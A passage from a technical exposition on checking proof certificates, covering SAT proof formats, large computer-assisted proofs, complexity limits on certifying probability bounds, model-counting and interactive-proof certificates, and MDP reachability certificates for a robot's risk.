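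The opposite approach is to write every step into the certificate. SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, produce the largest proofs of this type. Each condition is a list of alternatives, called a clause, such as "a or not b". To prove that the conditions cannot all hold, the solver adds clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches a contradiction.

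For example, take four clauses:

1. a or b
2. not a, or b
3. a, or not b
4. not a, or not b

The solver adds a fifth clause, b. The check starts by assuming that b is false. Clause 1 then makes a true and clause 2 fails, so b must be true. The five clauses together give a contradiction, because clause 5 makes b true, clause 3 then makes a true, and clause 4 fails.

In an older format called DRAT, the proof lists only the new clauses, and the checker has to find the earlier ones that lead to the conflict, perhaps among millions. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2017) introduced the LRAT format, which adds hints that give the numbers of those earlier clauses in the order they are used. Here the hints would be 1, 2 for the fifth clause and 5, 3, 4 for the contradiction. The checker looks up those clauses directly, much as a kernel fetches the earlier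 lines cited in a proof. An untrusted program can supply the hints, since a wrong hint only makes the check fail.

Hints make each step quick to check but don't reduce the number of steps. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. They showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Their DRAT proof that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. A year later, Heule showed that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without a single-coloured solution of a + b = c. His proof of this value, known as Schur number five, is about two petabytes long, and he certified it with a formally verified checker.

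Even a checker that read these files as fast as nano-lean reads Lean libraries would need about 25 days for the first and more than eight months for the second. Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes for the Pythagorean problem. It is almost 3,000 times smaller, but anyone who wants to check it must first reconstruct the full proof from it.

### Multiplying 3 × 3 matrices

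A proof from October 2026 combines a huge search with proof by reflection. The usual way to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices takes 27 multiplications of numbers. Julian Laderman found a method with 23 in 1976, and nobody knew whether 22 would be enough. Tomar (2026), in *The Rank of 3 × 3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂ Is 23*, proved that 22 is not enough if the only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The result covers bilinear methods, in which each multiplication is of a sum of entries from the first matrix by a sum of entries from the second.

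A method with 22 multiplications would need 22 sums of entries from the first matrix, and there are 511 possible sums. Tomar used symmetries and inequalities to reduce the possible choices to 75,327,600 sets. A computer search then showed that none of them can be completed to a working method. AI tools helped to find the proof and to write both the search programs and the Lean code. The proof doesn't depend on the search programs being correct, because they must produce certificates, and Tomar proved in Lean that the checkers for those certificates are sound.

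The certificates come to about 13 terabytes, far less than the SAT proofs, but checking them still took a lot of computation. In the first version of the proof, most checks run as compiled code, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. The computation took about 478,000 vCPU-hours (hours on one rented virtual processor), or around 55 years on one. This version also adds 4,381,047 axioms through native_decide, nearly all for separate batches of certificates.

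Tomar found that this method can fail when compiled code is out of date, because Lean looks up the code by name and doesn't check that it was built from the current definitions. Using a toy checker and an outdated compiled library, Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. To prevent this, the real proof records a cryptographic fingerprint of the code used in each batch. Tomar also re-ran 382 batches, mostly smaller ones, with Lean's much slower interpreter, and every result matched.

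A second version uses only the kernel and Lean's three standard axioms. Repeating the first calculation would have been impractical, since one of its searches had 740 billion nodes. Tomar replaced that search with a lemma, which has a short proof, and two searches that together are a tenth of the size. The kernel-only proof took about 530,000 vCPU-hours, only 11% more than the first version. The new mathematics made up for much of the kernel's slowness, but nobody can count on finding such a lemma.

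The proof's size also makes it hard to check a second time with an independent kernel. Tomar deleted most of the certificates after checking them, so anyone repeating the whole check would have to generate them again. A random sample covered about one in a thousand of the modules in the largest searches. Of the 9,165 sampled parts that belong to the final proof, 5,912 passed a replay with Lean's checker, and the other 3,253 could not run because they needed files that no longer existed.

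### The inequalities in the Kepler proof

The SAT and matrix proofs work through finite lists of cases, whereas much of the work in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture went into inequalities between real numbers. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and colleagues used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle for the formal proof, which they published in 2017. It depends on several hundred nonlinear inequalities, which Hales and colleagues split into more than 23,000 smaller ones. Checking these in HOL Light took about 5,000 processor-hours, which was most of the computing time for the proof.

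A simpler inequality shows why. Suppose the goal is to prove that x(1 − x) is never more than 0.3 when x lies between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 0.25. A program can use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Over the whole interval, x is at most 1 and 1 − x is at most 1, so this method only shows that the product is at most 1. On a piece from a to a + h, it gives the better bound (a + h)(1 − a). If the program cuts the interval into n equal pieces, with n even, the largest of these bounds is

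1/4 + 1/(2n).

Ten pieces are therefore enough to prove the limit of 0.3, but 0.26 takes 50 pieces and 0.251 takes 500. The closer the limit is to the true maximum, the longer the proof. Extra variables also lengthen it, because ten pieces for each of six variables make a million boxes. Hales and colleagues needed fewer boxes because they used Taylor approximations, which follow the shape of a function more closely than plain ranges.

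If each box takes about the same time to check, the total time is proportional to the number of boxes. Checking is then linear in the length of a proof that lists the boxes, as it is for Metamath proofs. The number of boxes needed depends on the inequality, the margin and the method of proof, not on the speed of the kernel.

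## Why some probability bounds may have no short certificate

The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples may be long only because nobody has found a shorter one, but some true bounds on probability may have no short certificate at all. If every true bound had one, that would disprove a central conjecture of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

### One run and all runs

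NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It adds one condition to Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system, which is that the certificate can't be longer than some fixed power of the input's length.

One bad run is enough to certify the claim "some run reaches harm." Suppose a page of code describes the warehouse, and every chance event in it depends on coin flips. The certificate is the list of flips from a bad run, and the checker runs the code with those flips to see whether the robot enters the zone. "At most 1% of runs reach harm" is a claim about all the runs together, so a single run can't refute it or provide much evidence for it.

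We can state the difference exactly using a Boolean circuit, which is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Let C be a circuit that takes n fair coin flips and outputs 1 exactly when they lead to harm. Let #C be the number of the 2ⁿ possible outcomes for which C outputs 1. The probability of harm is then #C/2ⁿ.

Suppose there are ten coin flips, and harm follows if at least nine come up heads. Of the 1,024 outcomes, 11 are harmful, so the risk is about 1.07%. A single outcome, ten bits long, shows that harm is possible, and a list of all 11 shows that the risk is above 1%. If only ten outcomes were harmful, the risk would be below 1%, but a list of those ten wouldn't prove it, because the checker would also need a reason to believe that the other 1,014 are harmless. With 100 flips, 1% of the outcomes is about 1.3 × 10²⁸, so a list would be too long to prove that the risk is above or below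 1%.

A function belongs to the class #P ("sharp P") if a polynomial-time program can turn each input into a circuit C for which #C is the function's value. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the matching class PP if a polynomial-time program can turn it into the question of whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of all outcomes. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses a standard example of a PP problem, which is deciding whether most assignments of true and false satisfy a given formula.

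Any other limit can take the place of one half. To ask whether #C is greater than t, add one flip to C. If the extra flip is heads, the new circuit D outputs whatever C does. If it is tails, D reads the other n flips as a binary number and outputs 1 when that number is below 2ⁿ − t. Then

#D = #C + 2ⁿ − t,

which is more than half of D's 2ⁿ⁺¹ outcomes exactly when #C > t. A similar trick with six extra flips turns a question about one half into a question about 1%. Deciding whether the risk is above 1% is therefore PP-complete, meaning that it is in PP and that every problem in PP translates into it. Deciding whether the risk is at most 1% is just as hard, because #C ≤ t means that C with its output reversed gives 1 on more than 2ⁿ − t − 1 outcomes.

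### What short certificates would imply

If every true claim of the form #C ≤ t had a certificate whose length and checking time were polynomial in the size of C, the problem of deciding such claims would be in NP. Every problem in PP can be translated into this one, so PP would be contained in NP.

When the bound t is 0, the claim is that no outcome is harmful. SAT solvers write enormous proofs for claims of this kind, and the problems that translate into them form the class coNP. If every true probability bound had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof, which would settle Cook and Reckhow's question of whether every tautology has one.

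Much more would follow from a theorem that Seinosuke Toda published in 1991. He proved that a polynomial-time program could solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it got instant answers to questions in PP. The hierarchy is a series of classes that add more and more alternations of "there is" and "for all". For example, "There is a run that reaches harm" belongs to the first level, and "There is a setting of the doors for which every run is safe" belongs to the second.

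Under the supposition above, each of those answers, whether yes or no, would have a short certificate. One file of polynomial length could hold all the questions, answers and certificates, and a checker could rerun the program, using the file to check each answer. The whole hierarchy would then be in NP, so it would collapse to its first level. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't collapse, but they have no proof.

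Even if they are right, the argument shows only that some circuits lack short certificates. It doesn't identify one, and many circuits have a structure that makes counting easy. If harm means at least 63 heads in 100 flips, the binomial formula gives a risk of about 0.6% in a few lines, even though nearly 10²⁸ outcomes are harmful. The argument also depends on limits so exact that a single outcome can determine whether the risk exceeds them. A few thousand random runs can distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 2% with high confidence, though not with certainty.

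Mathematicians have no guarantee of short proofs either, but they can put a difficult theorem aside and work on another. A gate has to either allow or block each proposed action, and it has to block even a safe action if there is no certificate short enough to check.

### Planning with full and compact descriptions

Littman and colleagues showed that a single action can encode a circuit that runs on coin flips. Their compact models describe a state by a list of true-or-false facts and an action by decision trees that give the probability that each fact is true afterwards. Given a formula, they define an action that sets the formula's variables at random, evaluates the formula, and records whether it came out true. The plan takes this action once. If a record of "true" counts as harm, the risk is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so checking a limit on the risk of even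 one action is as hard as any problem in PP. Longer plans are no harder to check, as long as they have no loops and are no longer than the model's description.

These questions are much easier for an explicit model. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the best policy is P-complete when the planner always sees the current state. This holds for plans with a fixed number of steps and for endless plans with either discounted or average costs. A program can therefore solve all three versions in polynomial time, but probably can't gain much by running on many processors. If the list of states is short enough, a gate could even solve the problem itself.

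The problem is harder when the planner can't fully see the state, and its difficulty also depends on how large a policy may be. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers policies that have short descriptions and run for a fixed number of steps. Under partial observation, calculating the expected reward of such a policy is PP-complete.

The table uses three larger classes. NP^PP contains the problems whose certificates a checker could verify if it got instant answers to PP questions. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains the problems a program can solve in exponential time.

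| Model | Question | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, state visible | Is the probability for a stated plan above the limit? | PL-complete (PL is part of P) | Littman and colleagues |
| Explicit, state visible | What is the best policy? | P-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| State partly hidden, fixed number of steps | What is the best policy, of any size? | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
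| State partly hidden, fixed number of steps | What is the best small policy? | NP^PP-complete | *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* |
| Compact | Is the probability for a stated plan without loops above the limit? | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Compact | Is the probability for a stated plan with loops above the limit? | PSPACE-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Compact | Is there a small plan without loops that exceeds the limit? | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
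| Compact | Is there any plan that exceeds the limit? | EXP-complete | Littman and colleagues |

In the first row, "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of states, which was 105 million for the warehouse with 20 doors. In the compact rows, it means polynomial in the length of the code. The last row matters if the certificate has to cover every plan the robot could follow. No polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question in that row for all compact models, and this doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

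### Questions that no program can settle

If the planner can't see the state and has no limit on the number of steps, even a small explicit model can be too hard to analyze. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every such model, whether some plan reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold.

Their result still applies when harm takes the place of the goal, so no program can always decide whether some plan exceeds the limit. If some plan does, then a finite plan does, and a checker can confirm this by computing that plan's probability. If every true claim that no plan exceeds the limit also had a certificate, however long, a program could search through plans and certificates side by side until it found one or the other. It would then always decide the question, which is impossible. So for any sound checker, some true safety claims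 of this kind have no certificate at all.

This problem can arise without chance. A hybrid automaton combines separate modes with continuous quantities, such as a heater that is on or off and a temperature that rises or falls. In 1995, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues studied automata in which each quantity changes at a rate between fixed bounds, which may depend on the mode. If the automaton resets a quantity whenever the bounds on its rate change, a program can decide whether the automaton ever reaches a given set of states. Without that condition, no program can decide this in every case, though an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular automaton is safe.

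Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues more broadly that no fixed verifier can certify all sufficiently complex safe behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, a sound theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". But Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that such a theory can't prove K(x) > n, even without the claim about compliance. The theory may still be able to prove that x complies. For example, if the policy is that x must end in 0, half of all strings comply, and most of those are complex, but each has a one-line proof of compliance. Hasan's conclusion that some safe cases escape certification therefore doesn't follow. The theorem also covers only which truths have proofs, not how long a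 proof takes to check.

### Certificates for exact counts

In practice, programs called model counters can often find the exact number of solutions of a formula with thousands of clauses. If each variable is assigned a probability, they can also compute the probability that the formula is true. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates for these results.

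Suppose the floor is wet with probability 0.3, and the robot slides into the zone with probability 0.02 on a wet floor and 0.001 on a dry one. The risk is

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0067.

The multiplications are valid because the state of the floor and the robot's grip depend on separate coin flips, and the addition is valid because the floor can't be both wet and dry. A counter called D4 turns a formula into a graph where both operations are always valid, because each "and" joins parts with no variables in common and each "or" joins parts that can't be true together. A checker can then calculate the exact probability in one pass from the bottom of the graph to the top. The certificate is the graph and a proof that it has the same solutions as the formula.

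The difficulty is that the graph can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Bryant and colleagues ran D4 on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and they fully verified 111 of those counts. Some proof files exceeded 150 gigabytes. Writing and checking the certificate typically took 12.5 times as long as the original count, and 177 times as long in the worst case. Writing proofs slows SAT solvers much less.

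In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) turn these certificates into Lean theorems. They obtained theorems for 96 of the same 180 formulas, and for 104 with more time. Among the 96, D4 took a median of 3.5 seconds to count, the generator took 30.3 seconds to write the certificate, and Lean took 15.7 seconds to process it, much of which was start-up time. The largest certificate Lean accepted was 33.9 gigabytes, and Lean timed out on one of 126.9 gigabytes. For typical formulas, then, a gate designed to rely on D4 would get its answer sooner by running D4 than by checking a certificate.

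Fichte and Szeider also proved that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where every row and column contains the same eight symbols. A list of the squares would be far too long to check. The proof combines 737 certified counts and required 7.9 terabytes of certificates and 90 hours of Lean time. It relies on compiled code because the kernel is too slow. For the small problem of covering a 4 × 4 board with dominoes, one part of the check took 24 seconds in the kernel and 16 milliseconds as compiled code. For a 6 × 6 board, the kernel needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory.

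Checkers for counts can make errors of their own. The formula "a or c", with a third variable b that it doesn't mention, has six solutions. Adding the clause "b, or not c" leaves four. A SAT solver may add this clause, because doing so can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, but a counter must not. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier certification system used a proof checker that allowed such steps, and confirmed that a dishonest counter could exploit this to certify a wrong result. Their own fast checker, which they had not verified, later gave wrong counts for 7 of Fichte and Szeider's 91 test certificates because it handled fractions incorrectly. Bryant and colleagues' verified checker got all 91 right, although its proof of correctness relied on two unproved lemmas from a library. Fichte and Szeider replaced the parts of the proof that used these lemmas with direct proofs.

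A gate needs only an upper limit on the risk, which half of the proof can provide. If the formula describes harm, the certificate must show that the graph leaves out no harmful outcome. This is the harder half, and it took a median of 77% of Fichte and Szeider's checking time, excluding start-up. But an engineer could write a formula for the safe outcomes instead. The certificate would then only have to show that every outcome in the graph is safe, since the risk can't be more than 1 minus the graph's probability. Bryant and colleagues produced this easier half for seven of the 12 formulas they couldn't fully verify.

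### Certificates for approximate counts

A counter called ApproxMC gives up exactness to handle larger problems. It adds random conditions to the formula, each requiring an odd, or an even, number of the variables in a random set to be true. Each condition removes about half of the solutions. If m conditions leave c solutions, few enough to list, the estimate is 2ᵐ × c. ApproxMC repeats this several times and takes the median. If N is the true count, the result lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

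In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved this guarantee once in Isabelle and designed a certificate for each run. For each round, the certificate gives m and two lists of solutions. The first shows that too many solutions remain after m − 1 conditions, and the second gives all the solutions that remain after m. The checker also needs a proof that the second list is complete. This is an ordinary SAT proof extended to handle the random conditions. The number of these proofs depends on δ but not on the number of variables.

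In Tan and colleagues' tests, ε was 0.8 and δ was 0.2, so each certificate had nine rounds. The checker verified 1,018 of 1,202 certificates and took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average. It exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit on 138 of the rest and the 5,000-second time limit on the other 46. They report the size of the SAT proofs only in comparison with an older format, which took up 30 times as much space on average.

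With these settings, an estimated risk of 1% means the true risk is between about 0.56% and 1.8%, with at least 80% confidence. This guarantee is too weak for most safety limits, but running more rounds raises the confidence with little extra computation. Because the error is relative, the method works as well for a risk of one in a billion as for a risk of 1%. The random bits become part of the trusted base, since a dishonest proposer who could choose them might pick conditions that remove most of the harmful outcomes. The bits in the original ApproxMC were slightly biased, and nobody noticed until Tan and colleagues built the certified version.

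### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker can sometimes avoid needing a long certificate by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a fast checker that uses random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can always get the checker to accept a true claim, and no prover has more than a tiny chance of getting it to accept a false one. IP is the class of problems that can be checked this way. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that IP includes every problem in PSPACE, and therefore every problem in PP.

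The method first turns the circuit into a polynomial. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, "p and q" becomes pq, and "p or q" becomes p + q − pq. The polynomial agrees with the circuit when every variable is 0 or 1, but the checker can also evaluate it at other numbers. The calculations use a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo 101.

Suppose harm happens when two flips x and y both come up heads. The polynomial is xy, and its sum over the four outcomes is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0. The checker asks for the sum over y only, as a polynomial g(x). The true answer is g(x) = x, but that gives g(0) + g(1) = 1, which contradicts the claim. So the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as g(x) = 0.

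The checker picks a random r and asks the prover to justify g(r) = 0. The true value is r, so the claim is true only if r is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Otherwise the prover must defend a new false claim with one variable fewer. Another round replaces y with a random s, and the checker can then calculate rs itself. The checker accepts the original false claim with probability at most 2/101. A circuit with n flips takes more rounds, including some that keep the polynomial's exponents small, but the checker never has to go through all 2ⁿ outcomes.

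Provers in the theory are hopelessly slow because they do go through all the outcomes. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, built one on binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that evaluate a formula one variable at a time and merge identical parts. If the diagrams take time T to solve a problem, their prover needs time proportional to T as well. For a circuit of size S with n variables, the checker needs time proportional to n²S and accepts a false claim with probability at most

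4nS/|F|,

where |F| is the size of the field, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ in their program. With 100 variables and 100,000 gates, this is less than 2 in 100 billion. The checker's time depends on the compact description and not on the diagrams, which may be exponentially larger.

Couillard and colleagues tested the program on 172 formulas containing "for all" and "there is", and it solved 96 of them within ten minutes each. Answering the checker's questions took about 2.8 times as long as solving the problem. The error probability was never above 10^−8.9, or about one in 800 million, and k repetitions reduce that bound to 10^−8.9k. On the largest problem in a separate set about a domino game, the prover took 25 seconds, the two programs exchanged 132 megabytes, and the checker took about one second. A rival tool produced an ordinary certificate of 7.5 gigabytes, which took almost an hour and a half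 to check, though its checker was written in Python, a slow language.

These were yes-or-no problems, and the program can't yet verify a count larger than its field, which a problem with as few as 61 coin flips can produce. To fix this, Couillard and colleagues suggest having the prover state the count before the checker picks a field at random. The prover must still build the diagrams, which for some circuits are too large for any computer. The gate also has to send the questions itself, because a recording of someone else's session proves nothing if the prover knew the random numbers in advance.

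## Finite models, where a probability bound can be checked exactly

When a gate can list every state and transition, checking a probability bound is much like checking a proof. The certificate gives one number for each state. At each state the checker does a short sum and compares the result with the certificate's number, just as a kernel compares each line of a proof with a few earlier ones. Unlike Couillard and colleagues' checker, this one doesn't need random questions, and its answer is exact.

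### One inequality for each state

Let T be the set of harmful states, and let x(s) be the certificate's upper limit on the risk of ever reaching T from state s. The checker tests these limits with the Bellman operator B, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which turns one list of numbers into another by looking one step ahead. If s is in T, then B(x)(s) = 1. Otherwise,

B(x)(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

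where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The certificate passes if B(x)(s) ≤ x(s) at every state.

For the delivery robot, x is 1 in the zone and 0 at the drop-off point. Suppose the certificate gives 0.022 for the loading bay. The short route gives 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.022 = 0.02176, and the long route gives 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.022, about 0.0021. Neither exceeds 0.022, so the certificate passes. It proves that no plan has a risk above 2.2%, even one that switches between routes, because the maximum covers both routes at every step. A certificate with 0.021 would fail, because the short route would give 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.021 = 0.02168, which is more than 0.021. The smallest number that passes is 1/46, the exact risk of always taking the short route.

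Looking one step ahead is enough because a list that starts as all zeros never rises above x, however many times B is applied. B is monotone, meaning that raising the numbers in a list never lowers the result. The zeros are no higher than x, so B of the zeros is no higher than B(x), which is no higher than x. The same holds after every further round. After n + 1 rounds, the list gives the highest probability of reaching harm within n steps. Its limit is the risk over any number of steps, so that risk can't be above x either.

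*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) derives this result from the Knaster-Tarski theorem. A fixed point of B is a list x with B(x) = x. For lists of numbers between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that a monotone function B has a least fixed point, which is the greatest lower bound m of all lists x with B(x) ≤ x. For every such x, m ≤ x, so B(m) ≤ B(x) ≤ x because B is monotone. B(m) is therefore also a lower bound, which gives B(m) ≤ m. Applying B to both sides gives B(B(m)) ≤ B(m), so B(m) is itself one of these lists. Hence m ≤ B(m), and so B(m) = m. The least fixed point of the Bellman operator is the exact list of risks, so every list x with B(x) ≤ x is an upper bound on them.

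### An example with three states

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate their certificates with states z, s and t, where t is the target. From s, one action leads to z, s or t with probability 1/3 each, and the other leads straight to t. From z, a controller can avoid t forever. The claim is that some plan keeps the probability of reaching t from s at or below 1/2. Because the claim is about some plan rather than every plan, B takes the minimum over the actions instead of the maximum.

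The certificate is x(z) = 0, x(s) = 1/2 and x(t) = 1. At s the checker calculates

min{1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1, 1} = min{1/2, 1} = 1/2,

which is no more than x(s), so s passes. Any value of x(s) from 1/2 to 1 would pass, but 0.4 would fail because the first action gives about 0.467. Loosening a limit isn't always harmless, though. If x(z) were 0.3, the first action would give 0.6, and s would fail unless x(s) rose as well. If the claim covered every plan, the second action would give 1, and only x(s) = 1 would pass.

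### Why lower bounds need more

Reversing the inequality to x ≤ B(x) doesn't prove a lower bound. A list with 1 at every state always satisfies it, because an average of ones is one. As a lower bound, that list would mean the robot is certain to reach the target, even from a place it can't leave.

The certificate therefore needs a ranking function r, which bounds each state's distance from the target. The target has rank 0, and a state with no guaranteed way of getting closer has rank infinity. For a claim about every plan, each action from a state with a finite rank must have at least one possible next state of lower rank. Only states with finite ranks may have x above 0. In the example, r(t) = 0, r(s) = 1 and r(z) is infinite, so x(z) must be 0. With these ranks, the same x also proves that every plan reaches t from s with probability at least 1/2.

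A claim that some plan reaches the target needs a further condition. Suppose that in one state the robot can either wait or go, and that going succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck. The true maximum is 1/2, but a certificate could give 1 if the checker accepted "wait" for the inequality x ≤ B(x) and "go" for the ranking test, which shows that the target is one step away. To prevent this, the certificate can include a witness strategy that names one action for each state, and the checker uses that action for both tests. Neither action in this example passes both. The certificate can also omit the strategy if the checker restricts the ranking test to actions that satisfy the inequality for x.

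| Claim | What the certificate contains |
|---|---|
| Every plan reaches T with probability at most p | x |
| Some plan reaches T with probability at most p | x |
| Every plan reaches T with probability at least p | x and a ranking function |
| Some plan reaches T with probability at least p | x and a ranking function, tied to a strategy |

A limit on harm is an upper bound on a probability, so a safety claim needs only x, without a ranking function. "The robot stays out of the zone with probability at least 98%" needs only x too, because it is the same claim as a risk of at most 2%. But a robot that never leaves the bay also satisfies this claim. To prove that the robot delivers at least 97% of the time, the proposer would need a lower bound on the probability of delivery.

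### Farkas certificates

An earlier kind of certificate comes from linear programming, which is optimisation under linear inequalities. In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) write a separate inequality for each action instead of taking a maximum. For the robot at the loading bay, the inequalities are 0.92x ≥ 0.02 for the short route and 0.951x ≥ 0.001 for the long one. A solution of these inequalities gives an upper bound for every plan, and it is the same list of numbers as before.

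To certify that some plan meets a probability bound, Funke and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives a contradiction. The weights are the certificate, one for each action in each state. Each weight can be read as the expected number of times the plan takes that action in that state.

Suppose the claim is that some plan has a risk of at most 0.11%. The certificate gives 0 for the short route and 1000/951 for the long one. The checker confirms that 0.951 × 1000/951 = 1, as it should be for a single delivery, and that the risk is 0.001 × 1000/951 = 1/951, or about 0.105%.

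These certificates require every plan to eventually reach either the goal or failure. A robot that can wait in the bay forever violates this requirement. The usual remedy is to find the end components, which are groups of states where a plan can stay forever, and merge each group into a single state. The checker then has to trust the merging or check it too. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates work for any finite MDP without merging.

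A plan must often meet several requirements at once, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9 and encountering an error with probability at most 0.2. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends Farkas certificates to such combinations. The robot's 1000/951 crossings also prove a delivery rate of 0.95 × 1000/951, or about 99.9%, so one set of weights covers both requirements. To show that no plan can meet several requirements together, the certificate gives each requirement a weight and proves that no plan can reach the weighted total.

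In their tests, finding the numbers was quick once the linear program was built. The largest version of a model of how devices choose network addresses had 12,881 states. Its linear program took an average of 72 seconds to build and 0.05 seconds to solve.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers requirements on endless behaviour, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The certificate must show which of these requirements a plan can satisfy by staying in each end component. Its size is linear in the size of the explicit model but exponential in the number of requirements. Unless NP = coNP, there is in general no small certificate showing that every end component fails at least one requirement. A complicated specification can therefore make a certificate long even when the model is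 small.

Certifying the end components themselves added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of the models tested. Some models with more than 15 million states, or with many end components, took almost twice as long or timed out.

### Certificates from a working model checker

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker. A model checker is a program that calculates whether a model meets a specification. Storm builds the explicit model from a short description and computes upper and lower bounds that differ by at most about one part in a million at each state. A separate checker reads the model and the certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that this checker is sound, and generated its code with Isabelle. The checker does all its calculations with exact fractions.

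They compared several ways of finding certificates on 447 benchmark problems, allowing each run 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. One of the two main methods, exact policy iteration, picks a plan, solves its equations in fractions, and improves the plan until no change helps. The other, interval iteration, applies B repeatedly to a list of zeros and a list of ones until the results nearly meet. It uses faster floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors can make a certificate invalid, so Storm rounds in the safe direction and smooths the steps. Together the two methods solved and certified 396 of the 447, and each solved many problems that the other couldn't.

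Finding a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but the search usually ran out of time above 10 million. The verified checker finished within a few seconds at about 100,000 states and usually within 30 seconds at about a million. Much of that time was spent reading the files into memory, so a better file format would make it faster. Adding the verified check to exact policy iteration roughly doubled the running time on the problems that still finished. At present, the certificates make the answers more trustworthy but don't save much time. They also exposed mistakes in Storm's new code while Chatterjee and colleagues were writing it.

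Exact fractions add work because their numerators and denominators can grow very long, and in a large model they may have hundreds of digits. A loose bound can avoid this. For the robot, if the limit is 2.5%, a bound of 0.022 works as well as the exact 1/46.

### The cost of visiting every state

If the fractions stay short, checking takes time roughly linear in the size of the explicit model. Each yes/no variable doubles that size, as each door did in the warehouse example. Twenty variables give about a million states, and 40 give about a trillion. If a million states take 30 seconds to check, a trillion take about a year. At eight bytes per number, the certificate alone for the 40-variable model would fill almost nine terabytes.

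At the same rate, checking the warehouse with 20 doors would take about 52 minutes, and checking the one with 50 doors would take more than 100,000 years. Even a checker a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more doors in the same time.

The explicit model must also be trusted, because Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the code that builds it from the short description, or the code that writes and reads the files. If that code omitted the robot's transition into the zone, the checker would correctly accept a risk of zero for the wrong model. A checker could instead work out each state's successors from the short description. Baier and colleagues suggest a check of this kind for the larger model they build by combining an MDP with its requirements. Checking this way would leave much less unverified code to trust, but the checker would still have to visit every state.

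### One formula for millions of states

A symbolic certificate replaces the list of numbers with a formula. Batz, Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants* (2022), using a program that sends 8 million packets over an unreliable connection. Each attempt to send a packet fails with probability 0.001, and the whole transmission fails if the same packet is lost ten times in a row. The explicit model has about 80 million states, one for almost every combination of the number of packets sent and the number of recent losses.

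Their certificate for a failure probability of at most 0.9 is

x = 0.9 − α · sent + β · fail,

with α = 9/80,000,000 and β = 79,991/720,000,000. It applies while the transmission is running, and x is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. A checker has to show that x never rises on average, and three cases are enough:

- If fail is 0, a successful attempt lowers x by α and a loss raises it by β. The average change is −0.999α + 0.001β, which is slightly below zero.
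- If fail is between 1 and 8, a success also resets fail to 0, so x falls further.
- If fail is 9, let u be the value of x after a success. The value before the attempt is u + α + 9β = u + 0.001. A loss makes x equal to 1, so the average afterwards is 0.999u + 0.001, which is no higher.

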